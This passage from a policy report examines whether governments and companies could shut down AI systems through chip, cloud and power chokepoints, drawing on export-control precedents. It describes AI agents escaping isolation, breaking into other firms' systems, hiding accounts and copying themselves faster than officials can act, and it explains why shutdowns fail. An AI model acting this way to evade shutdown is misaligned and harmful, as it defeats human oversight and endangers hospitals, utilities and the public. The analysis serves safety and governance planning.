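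| 2 | Disconnect it and cancel its passwords and access keys | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its systems |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchanges, colocation companies | One connection remains, or the legal authority is doubtful |
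| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

Their example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in rented space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new access for itself under the firm's verified billing account and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. The model's developer can't shut the agent down because it doesn't control the agent or its hardware. Nobody has a complete list of accounts to cancel.

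Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a middle case, a moderately dangerous agent on known hardware. In a catastrophe that threatened the whole country, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In this case they would probably try to follow the law, which has no fast procedure for shutting the agent down. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that power regulators never planned for urgently cutting off an industrial site because its computers were causing harm thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere during the proceedings.

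Cutting grid power might also fail to shut down a data center, because data centers have backup power. In two recent incidents, it kept them running after they lost their grid connection. Shutting them down would then also require an order to the data center operator, whose refusal was the reason for ordering the utility to cut power.

This makes the operator's voluntary action on rung 4 more important than the dramatic image of pulling the plug suggests. It also makes the hyperscalers better coalition members, since each can act on hundreds of thousands of chips without involving a court, a carrier or a utility. A colocation company with many small tenants has less information and more reason to wait for an order.

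Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to American authority over facilities where companies run American frontier models. They leave out international coordination and warn that a shutdown is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can find it and issue an order. Richardson and colleagues' findings suggest that American operators could use some of the lower rungs abroad, because an American cloud company can cancel accounts and stop servers in other countries. Rungs 5 and 6 would stay local because the US government cannot order, for example, a German utility to disconnect a building.

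### The cost to other users

If a coalition switched off everything, most of the people affected would have nothing to do with the danger. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. Its newer median estimates, from September, add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five. That is 38 percent of the chips running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or 51 percent if they take six, so the May estimate holds only if installation is fairly quick.

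The other users include smaller language model companies, businesses running open models, and people using AI for images, audio or biology. A large amount of AI computing also goes to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Meta's and Google's services. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business.

If a coalition had tried to stop OpenAI at the end of 2025 by shutting down all five hyperscalers, it would have switched off 14.2 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI was using at most 1.7 million. At least 88 percent of the lost computing capacity would have been for others' use. Closing only OpenAI's accounts would spare them, but it would still cut off the around a billion people who use OpenAI's products.

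Stopping only OpenAI's research would be less disruptive. The company split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so in principle about half of it could have kept running. But someone would have to verify which computing was used for research. OpenAI could report this itself, and a cloud company might infer some of it from patterns of activity. Barnett hopes that monitoring could distinguish training from inference without revealing much else, but also expects people to look for ways to fool it.

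At a rent of $5 an hour for each H100-equivalent, 71 percent of today's stock would earn about $4.5 billion a day, which gives a rough idea of what switching it off would cost. Customers' own losses would add to that, and some could be much larger than the rent, for example if a hospital or a bank could no longer run software it depended on. On these numbers, a general power-down lasting an afternoon is conceivable, but one lasting months would need the agreement of governments and compensation for at least some of the people who lost service.

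Partial coverage also works poorly for this third aim. If only the five hyperscalers shut down, the world would lose most of its AI services while 15 million H100-equivalents kept running. The remaining owners could sell that capacity to whoever paid most, including the developers the shutdown was supposed to stop.

### One company's 35 seconds

A single company can stop its own work much faster than any of these procedures suggests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from November 18, 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release, including a system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. The system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, covers all the company's research jobs that run models.

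Each time a research job needs more output from a model, it sends a request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if someone has marked it for termination. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the engine temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to shorten this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests from frontier research jobs. Public services such as ChatGPT have separate shutdown arrangements.

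The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop the job, and the steps before that can take much longer. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a badly configured part of the network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's monitors now stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet.

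All of this happened inside one company, with one set of managers and its own software. Control Room cannot stop a stolen copy running on a different inference engine, because that engine would not check for OpenAI's permission. It also has no effect on other companies' systems. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although OpenAI could stop the model on its own servers, it could not secure Hugging Face's.

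In a coalition, several companies would have to recognize the same danger and agree on what to stop. Giving each of them a 35-second switch would barely shorten that discussion. Suppose five companies each needed two and a half hours on average to reach a decision, independently of one another, and that their times varied in the way waiting times for random events often do. The last of the five would then decide after an average of

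2.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 5.7 hours

A system with access to its own weights could send about 25 one-terabyte copies over a single 10-gigabit line in 5.7 hours, but only about 4 percent of one copy in 35 seconds.

The companies could save time by agreeing beforehand which alarms would require them all to stop, and by letting the engineers on duty act without asking executives. This would work best for a narrow action, such as suspending one customer's accounts at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, because a mistake would be fairly cheap to reverse. But a false alarm that switched off all five hyperscalers' chips for an hour would waste nearly $190 million in rent alone, so the engineer on duty would have a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

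## What happened when governments and companies used these chokepoints?

No group of companies has yet jointly cut off an AI system. The closest evidence comes from cases where suppliers refused chips, machines or cloud services to particular customers.

| Case | Who gave the order | Who had to act | How fast | What stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers for Southeast Asia, 2026 | US government | Nvidia, through its server makers | About a week after the rule took effect | New deliveries to four countries | Chips already installed |
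| EUV machines for China, 2019 | Dutch government, under US pressure | ASML | About a year of talks | The first delivery, and all later ones | Sales of older machines |
| Huawei's chips, 2020 | US government | TSMC | New orders at once, the rest in four months | Production of Huawei's best chips | Huawei's stockpile |
| Parler, 2021 | Nobody outside the companies | Amazon, after Google and Apple | About a day's notice | The whole service, for five weeks | Nothing that users could reach |
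| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Nobody directly; the EU had imposed sanctions | Microsoft | Four days after the sanctions | Email and Teams, for eight days | The refinery |

### The November 2026 rule

US export controls long focused on where chips were shipped, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them over the internet from a data center in Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

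The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the new rule. The bureau's press release is dated Sunday, November 15. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau filed the text for public inspection on November 16, and the rule took effect on November 19.

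The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two main restrictions. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in the United States. They also need a license to send them to any data center in the world that they know will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or in another country under a US arms embargo. The second restriction exempts recommender systems.

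"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, and the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758 H100s

A limit of 758 H100s is far too low for a frontier training run, and the rule counts data centers together if they are networked to work as one. But 758 H100s could run 47 copies of a model that needs 16 chips. The limit is therefore suited to slowing Chinese developers but would do little against a runaway system.

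Data centers that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The bureau warns that operators who carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", but it does not claim that it can switch their chips off. It is trying to control installed chips by threatening the supply of new ones, which should work on a cloud company that plans to grow. An owner content with its current chips would lose little by ignoring the warning, at least until those chips wear out.

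### Nvidia's halt

By November 26, a week after the rule took effect, Nvidia had told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers containing its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) attributes this to the *Financial Times*. The *New York Times* reported it independently, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

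The rule required licenses for many of these shipments but did not ban them, and one executive complained that there was no guidance on how to apply. Nvidia seems to have stopped deliveries while it worked out what the rule allowed. An industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* called the suspension temporary, but nobody has announced an end date.

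Nvidia could stop several server assemblers with one instruction, even though assembly itself is not a chokepoint, because they cannot build Nvidia's servers without its chips. A coalition that wanted to stop deliveries at this late stage could therefore start with the chip designers instead of persuading each server maker.

Banks also withheld financing, although the rule does not apply to loans. EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* cites reports that lenders stopped providing about $500 million for a project involving ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and that a bank declined to finance a Malaysian data center serving Alibaba.

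Offices within one government needed months to agree on the rule, so the week between the rule and the halt understates how long the whole process took. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) shows that officials were already considering such limits in August. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pushed for action for months and that the Commerce Department had stood in the way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, an arrangement that a former State Department official called unprecedented.

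Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied President Trump to keep export controls loose. But by early November, the company was reportedly telling foreign cloud providers that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nvidia apparently began to tighten its terms before the law required it to, perhaps because it expected the law to change.

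Chinese companies also had warning of the rule. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) cites a November 12 Reuters report that China's main cloud providers and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia computing abroad. Officials were then planning to apply the rule to seven countries, including Norway and South Africa, which are not on the final list.

### What kept running in Southeast Asia

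The chips already in the region's data centers stayed on, and their owners looked for new customers. The head of Liquid Compute, a New York startup that tracks the market, said Asian cloud companies were trying to sell US buyers capacity meant for Chinese customers (cited in Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The rent for a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7 percent in under a month, to $7.19 an hour. That was still above the $4.55 charged a year earlier, so the capacity is unlikely to stay unused for long.

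If American AI developers rent those chips, the rule will have moved computing power from one group of developers to another without reducing the total. That would be a success if the aim were to hold back a particular country or company, but it would not help a coalition trying to halt AI training everywhere.

The effect on China is still mostly a forecast. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the economist Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that computing rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of that rented computing comes from Southeast Asia, so China would lose roughly 15 percent of its total computing if it could no longer rent any there.

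That loss could hurt the leading developers much more than the average suggests, because they rent abroad to get the newest chips for training. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November but may now need until early 2027 or later, partly because American companies have made it harder for rivals to train models on their chatbots' answers. Both developers expect to continue their work more slowly.

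The Chinese government has said it could retaliate. Garcia Herrero points to China's control of rare earths, which many electronics makers need, and to a US-Chinese trade truce that ends on January 10. How much the rule harms the United States may therefore depend on talks that have little to do with AI.

### ASML's undelivered machine

The Dutch government blocked the export of a single EUV machine before it left the factory. The Chinese foundry SMIC had ordered the machine from ASML in 2018, and the Dutch government had granted an export license. American officials then tried to stop the sale. According to a January 2020 Reuters report, they first checked whether American parts made up at least a quarter of the machine's value, which would have let them block the sale themselves. The share was too low, so they had to persuade the Dutch.

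American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, American officials gave him an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China getting EUV technology. ASML's export license had just expired, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

About a year of diplomacy thus led to a refusal that has lasted more than seven years. The refusal has been easy to maintain because it requires only one government to withhold one company's license, and no rival can fill the order. ASML lost little because other customers were waiting for the few machines it could build.

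Older DUV machines were harder to restrict. The United States introduced broad controls on chip-making equipment in October 2022, then spent months persuading the Netherlands and Japan to follow, because their companies sold competing or complementary machines. The Dutch rules took effect in September 2023, and ASML could use some existing licenses until the end of that year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. ASML attributed much of the increase to old orders it could now fill, but Chinese fabs also had a reason to take delivery before the restrictions tightened.

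Those machines are still in use. SMIC has used DUV equipment to make chips that other foundries normally make with EUV, by printing a pattern in several passes. The refusal made Chinese production slower and more expensive, but it did not shut down any existing fab.

### TSMC and Huawei

The United States needed two attempts to cut Huawei off from TSMC. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which required exporters to get a license before selling it American technology. The restrictions applied to foreign products only if they contained enough American content, normally 25 percent by value. TSMC concluded that its chips fell below that level and kept supplying Huawei.

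On May 15, 2020, the US Commerce Department began restricting Huawei's chips based on how foundries made them rather than what the chips contained. Any foundry that used American equipment or software now needed a license to make chips that Huawei had designed. The rule covered TSMC, as well as Samsung and SMIC, which Huawei might otherwise have used instead. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after that day and shipped its last existing orders by September 14. In August the department extended the rule to standard chips designed by other companies, which Huawei could have bought as substitutes.

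Once the rule covered the right stage of production, the refusal took effect immediately for new orders and within four months for the rest. Finding that stage took most of the time. The first order had failed for a full year because it relied on American parts in the chip, which TSMC hardly used, instead of the American machines its fab could not run without.

Huawei provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC's revenue still grew about 31 percent in dollars in 2020, as other customers took over the capacity Huawei had used.

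Huawei had spent heavily on stocks of chips and parts after the 2019 listing, and once warned of the September deadline, it hurried to collect finished chips. The stockpile let Huawei launch a new flagship phone in October 2020 but was not enough to keep the business at its old size. Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, that November, and its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. In August 2023, almost three years after TSMC's last shipment, it released a phone whose main processor SMIC had made without EUV machines.

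TSMC also went on making chips for Huawei without realizing it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a logic die made by TSMC. TSMC matched the die to an order from the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, stopped supplying the company and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had more than two million of these TSMC dies. Huawei puts two in each of its newer accelerators, so the dies could have supplied up to a million accelerators.

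TSMC had failed to recognize the customer rather than defied the order, even though a foundry works with a designer for months before making a chip and has far fewer customers than a cloud company. The November 2026 rule also tries to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster, it leaves foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

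### Parler and Nayara Energy

Cloud companies have moved faster than chip makers. Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, critics accused Parler of hosting calls for violence. Google removed Parler's app from its store on January 8, and Apple did the same on January 9. Amazon, which ran Parler's servers, gave Parler notice on January 9 and suspended its service the next night.

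Three large companies that compete in several markets acted against the same customer within about three days, though no government had told them to and they apparently had no agreement. They were responding to the same public event under the same public pressure, and each could see what the others had done. This is the best precedent for cloud companies following one another's refusals instead of exploiting them.

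Parler sued Amazon, arguing among other things that Amazon had conspired with Twitter in breach of the Sherman Act. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service and found almost no evidence of a conspiracy. The ruling suggests that cloud companies are much safer making the same decision separately than agreeing on it together. It does not show that they could openly agree on a boycott, because it came at an early stage of the case and concerned alleged collusion with one of Parler's competitors.

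Parler came back on February 15, hosted by a small company in Los Angeles. Parler had millions of users, and its chief executive had said that other suppliers dropped it too, but it needed only five weeks to find a willing host. However, a social network needs only ordinary servers, which are far easier to find than the accelerators a frontier developer would have to replace.

Microsoft reversed its withdrawal from Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, even sooner. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of Nayara, and the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025. Four days later, Microsoft suspended the Outlook email and Teams accounts of Nayara's employees. The EU had not sent Microsoft an order about those accounts, and Microsoft appears to have decided for itself that the sanctions required the suspension.

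Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It also moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff. Microsoft restored the accounts on July 30, before the court had ruled, and said it was in talks with the EU about continuing service. The refinery operated throughout, although the sanctions made it harder to find ships and sell fuel.

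The Nayara case shows a limit to the power that comes from having American operators in other countries. Microsoft could lock out a company in India within minutes. But it had staff, customers and assets in India, where a court could act against it, and it gave way in eight days to a customer that was a tiny part of its business. An AI developer backed by a national government would have put far more pressure on Microsoft.

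### What carries over to an AI shutdown

The chip cases support the claim that a few governments can hold back the supply of new hardware for years. They are good evidence that the slow aim, a halt to the training of stronger systems, is feasible. ASML and TSMC both obeyed the rules even though they lost sales, and the Dutch and American governments each had to watch only a handful of companies. Governments deliberately limited the refusals to China or to one Chinese company, and everyone else could keep buying.

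Companies lost little money by complying because they had other buyers. TSMC sold Huawei's former capacity to other customers, and Nvidia can do the same with the servers it is holding back, since buyers reportedly wait 26 to 40 weeks for a new B300 order. In a worldwide halt, there would be no other buyers of AI chips. Nvidia would lose most of its revenue, and TSMC and the memory makers would have to fall back on phones and ordinary computers. These cases don't show how those companies, or the governments that tax them, would behave if refusing to supply AI chips threatened the companies' own business.

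The targets also had time to prepare, which they used to stockpile, rent abroad or take early delivery. Companies like Huawei can only do this with physical goods, which take weeks to buy and ship. An AI system could copy itself many times in the day or so of notice that Amazon gave Parler. A cut-off aimed at a runaway system would therefore have to come without notice, and of the five cases, only Microsoft's suspension of Nayara came close to that.

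Every supplier also knew, or thought it knew, which customer it was refusing. Huawei, Parler and Nayara were identifiable companies that responded by suing or looking for another supplier. The Sophgo order shows how badly a refusal can fail when the customer appears under another name. A runaway AI system renting servers through a stolen or borrowed account would present every cloud company with that problem at once, and none of them would have months of chip design work during which to notice it.

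A voluntary AI shutdown would require Microsoft, Amazon and Google to agree to shut down products they sell, a decision that rival companies have not yet faced. Amazon, Apple and Google all dropped Parler, but they had no stake in it and lost almost nothing by doing so.

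## Are new suppliers and national programs moving chip production out of reach?

A new chip supplier weakens the cut-off coalition only if it could keep producing after the coalition's members refused to deal with it. Most of the suppliers that governments and investors are now funding could not, because they add a factory or a chip design at one stage of production but still buy machines, wafers or memory from the same few companies as everyone else.

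Losing some suppliers would disrupt production sooner than losing others. A company that loses its HBM supplier can't finish accelerators once its stock runs out, but a fab that already has ASML's machines can keep using them as long as it can get parts and maintenance.

### Google, Amazon and other designers

Google and Amazon offer AI developers the main alternatives to Nvidia's chips. The Information reported in October 2026 that OpenAI planned to buy Google's TPUs, as Anthropic already does. Amazon announced in February that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had arrived. Epoch AI treats 1.5 Trainium2 chips as equivalent to one H100, so Amazon's 1.4 million equal about 930,000 H100s.

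Like Nvidia, both companies still depend on TSMC and the three HBM makers. If TSMC stopped making AI chips, all three designers would run out of them at about the same time.

A few designs don't use HBM. Groq, a startup whose business Nvidia largely absorbed, and its competitor Cerebras store data in memory on the logic chip. This memory is very fast but small. A Groq chip holds only a few hundred megabytes, so storing a terabyte model would take thousands of chips. The Groq 3 also avoids TSMC because Samsung makes it, but Samsung needs ASML's machines to print it.

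### Foundries outside Taiwan

TSMC's customers have good reason to look for another foundry. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reports that TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometer lines in the second quarter of 2026, which was not enough to meet demand. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) reports that the company's newer 2-nanometer lines are on course to reach 100,000 a month.

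Samsung comes closest to being a second source for a whole accelerator, because it makes leading-edge logic dies and HBM and can also package them. Tesla's order, which runs to 2033, is for chips from a new Samsung fab in Taylor, Texas. If ASML refused to serve Samsung, Samsung's existing fabs might keep running for a year or two. A coalition that wanted to stop production sooner would need Samsung to join.

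Intel started volume production on its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in late 2025, at first mostly for its own PC processors. Intel can package chips but would have to buy HBM. The US government has owned about a tenth of Intel since August 2025, so it could press the company as a shareholder as well as a regulator.

TSMC's Arizona fabs change which governments have to agree to stop chip production, although they add no new company. The fabs have made 4-nanometer chips since late 2024. In October 2025 Nvidia presented the first Arizona-made wafer of its Blackwell accelerators, but the wafers then still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and finer chips will eventually be in Arizona. Once chips from Arizona can be packaged in the United States, an order from the Taiwanese government alone might not stop the fabs if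 the U.S. government wanted them to continue.

Japan is paying for a new company, Rapidus, to make 2-nanometer chips in Hokkaido with technology from IBM. Rapidus installed its first EUV machine in December 2024, made test transistors in July 2025 and planned mass production for 2027. It would give customers another leading-edge foundry, but ASML could stop it from growing by not selling it more machines, and its customers would still need HBM from the same three suppliers. The Japanese government already has authority over most of the world's photoresist and would also have authority over Rapidus.

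The European and Indian programs mostly concern older chips. TSMC and three European partners are building a fab in Dresden to make 12- to 28-nanometer chips, mainly for cars and industrial equipment, with production due in late 2027. The European Union wants 20 percent of the world chip market by 2030, but its auditors reported in 2025 that it was on course for less than 12 percent. The Indian company Tata is building a fab in Gujarat to make 28-nanometer and older chips with technology from the Taiwanese foundry PSMC.

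| Supplier | Output, customers or dates | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Google's and Amazon's accelerators | Google: 2 million H100-equivalents in Q3 2026 | TSMC and the HBM makers |
| Samsung's foundry | Tesla, Nvidia's Groq 3 | ASML |
| Intel's foundry | Volume production of 18A since late 2025 | ASML and the HBM makers |
| TSMC in Arizona | 4-nanometer chips since late 2024, including Nvidia's | TSMC's management, ASML and the HBM makers |
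| Rapidus | Mass production planned for 2027 | ASML and the HBM makers |
| Dresden and Gujarat | Older chips, from about 2027 | Foreign machines and Taiwanese technology |

Older fabs still matter somewhat for AI. Google's first TPU, from 2015, was a 28-nanometer chip with ordinary memory. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so matching one H100 would take more than 20 of them. Such chips would be impractical for a frontier training run, since matching 100,000 H100s would take more than two million of them. But a few hundred could slowly run a single copy of a model, and dozens of fabs around the world could make them.

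### New light sources for lithography

Dependence on ASML would end only if somebody built a competing machine. The American startup xLight is working on one part, a new kind of EUV light source. Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reports that the company, chaired by former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, is raising $350 million for it. Today each EUV machine has its own light source. xLight wants to supply many machines from one installation, according to Liang (2026), in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*.

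xLight hopes to work with ASML, so its success would probably strengthen ASML's position. It could, however, weaken Trumpf's, because machines that got their light from outside would not need Trumpf's lasers. Trumpf might then lose its power to halt the production of EUV machines alone, while Zeiss would keep it.

Another American startup, Substrate, announced in October 2025 that it was developing X-ray lithography and wanted to produce chips by 2028. If it succeeded, it would not need ASML, but the US government could still include it in a coalition because it is an American company. Nearly every second source outside China is likewise in a country whose government would have to take part anyway.

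### Huawei and Cambricon

China is the exception because its government is trying to build domestic replacements for every stage of chip production. Export controls have already denied Chinese companies EUV machines, TSMC's best processes and the latest HBM, apart from what they smuggle or stockpiled earlier, so China is also an example of what remains after a partial cut-off.

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the most important Chinese substitute for Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 200,000 of its 910B chips and 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2025. Together they equal about 530,000 H100s in computing power, with a likely range of 450,000 to 620,000. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI had no published figure for the 910C's 8-bit speed and assumed it was double the 16-bit speed.

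Many of those chips contained parts from outside China. Until recently, Huawei used imported HBM and logic dies from TSMC, including those that Sophgo had ordered. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at only 200,000 chips. Epoch AI suggests that this figure may cover only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain. If so, Huawei's independent output was between 70,000 H100-equivalents (if all the chips were 910Bs) and about 150,000 (if all were 910Cs).

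Huawei's designs are improving quickly. Its newer 950PR performs between Nvidia's H100 and H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of the training version of its next generation, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand. Launching a chip earlier does not by itself increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

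Cambricon, a Beijing designer that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is much smaller. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, according to its annual report. Epoch AI estimates that about 7,000 of these were small chips for other devices and roughly 110,000 were Cambricon's main accelerator, the Siyuan 590. Each Siyuan 590 is equivalent to about 0.26 of an H100, so the year's sales equal about 29,000 H100s. Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, some of them a faster model.

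### SMIC's capacity and yield

Huawei and Cambricon both depend on SMIC. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, calls SMIC China's only foundry for 7-nanometer-class chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers or finer by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines alone have about three times SMIC's projected 2026 capacity, and each 3-nanometer wafer holds far more transistors.

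Analysts disagree about whether SMIC is the main constraint on Chinese accelerators. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) says it is. SemiAnalysis calculates that 20,000 wafers a month would be more than enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, and that all of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce tens of millions of dies a year. On those figures, Huawei should run out of memory long before logic dies. Both accounts could be right if SMIC serves Huawei first and leaves smaller designers waiting.

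It is hard to tell from SMIC's finances whether chip production is moving out of reach. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. But when SMIC's co-chief executive described the growing demand for "AI-related chips", his examples were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which data centers need but which aren't accelerators.

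### Fine patterns without EUV

SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips on DUV machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers, against 13.5 for EUV. The narrowest line a machine can print in one pass is roughly

width = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in a good one. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. They can print lines about 43 nanometers wide (0.3 × 193 / 1.35). Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and can print lines about 12 nanometers wide.

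The name "7-nanometer" is a marketing label, and the narrowest wires on such a chip are around 20 nanometers wide. That is still too fine for a single DUV pass, so the fab prints the pattern in parts. It prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Two passes halve the spacing and four quarter it. In another version, the fab prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the lines, which leaves two thin walls of film where each line had been.

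Each extra pass takes machine time and can ruin the chip, for example if the second set of lines lands slightly too close to the first. Suppose a chip has ten very fine layers, each needing one EUV pass or an average of 3.5 DUV passes, and each pass spoils 2 percent of the dies. The usable share would be

- with EUV: 0.98¹⁰ = 82 percent
- with DUV: 0.98³⁵ = 49 percent

The DUV fab would get 40 percent fewer usable dies from the same number of wafers, and the fine layers would take 3.5 times as many passes. These inputs are illustrative, but real yields at SMIC have been low. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's latest AI chips were usable, up from about 20 percent a year earlier.

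Smaller dies are one way to reduce the losses. If defects fall on the wafer at random and 40 percent of dies escape them, then about 63 percent of dies half that size would escape (the square root of 0.4). Designers can then join several small dies in one package. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether this approach, combined with a doubling of SMIC's wafer capacity, could make Chinese accelerators commercially viable. Neither change would give Chinese designers the finer transistors that make Nvidia's chips more efficient, so their data centers would need more silicon and electricity for the same work.

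### Chinese high-bandwidth memory

A foreign refusal to supply China currently does the most damage at the memory stage. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume as of late November 2026. Wccftech's *China's largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk* reports that Huawei has relied on Samsung memory it stockpiled before the United States restricted sales. Other Chinese companies buy HBM through unofficial channels for several times the normal price.

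The Chinese memory maker CXMT plans to start limited production of HBM3E around the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). HBM3E brought in most HBM revenue worldwide in the second quarter. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's chips are usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT would have to start 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, and Samsung is already selling the next generation, HBM4.

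No ordinary company would start production at that yield if its customers could buy from SK Hynix. CXMT's customers can't legally do so, and several Chinese designers have raised their accelerator prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs have risen. A low yield therefore limits Chinese HBM production but doesn't prevent it. If CXMT eventually matched SK Hynix's yield, the same production lines would produce almost three times as much memory.

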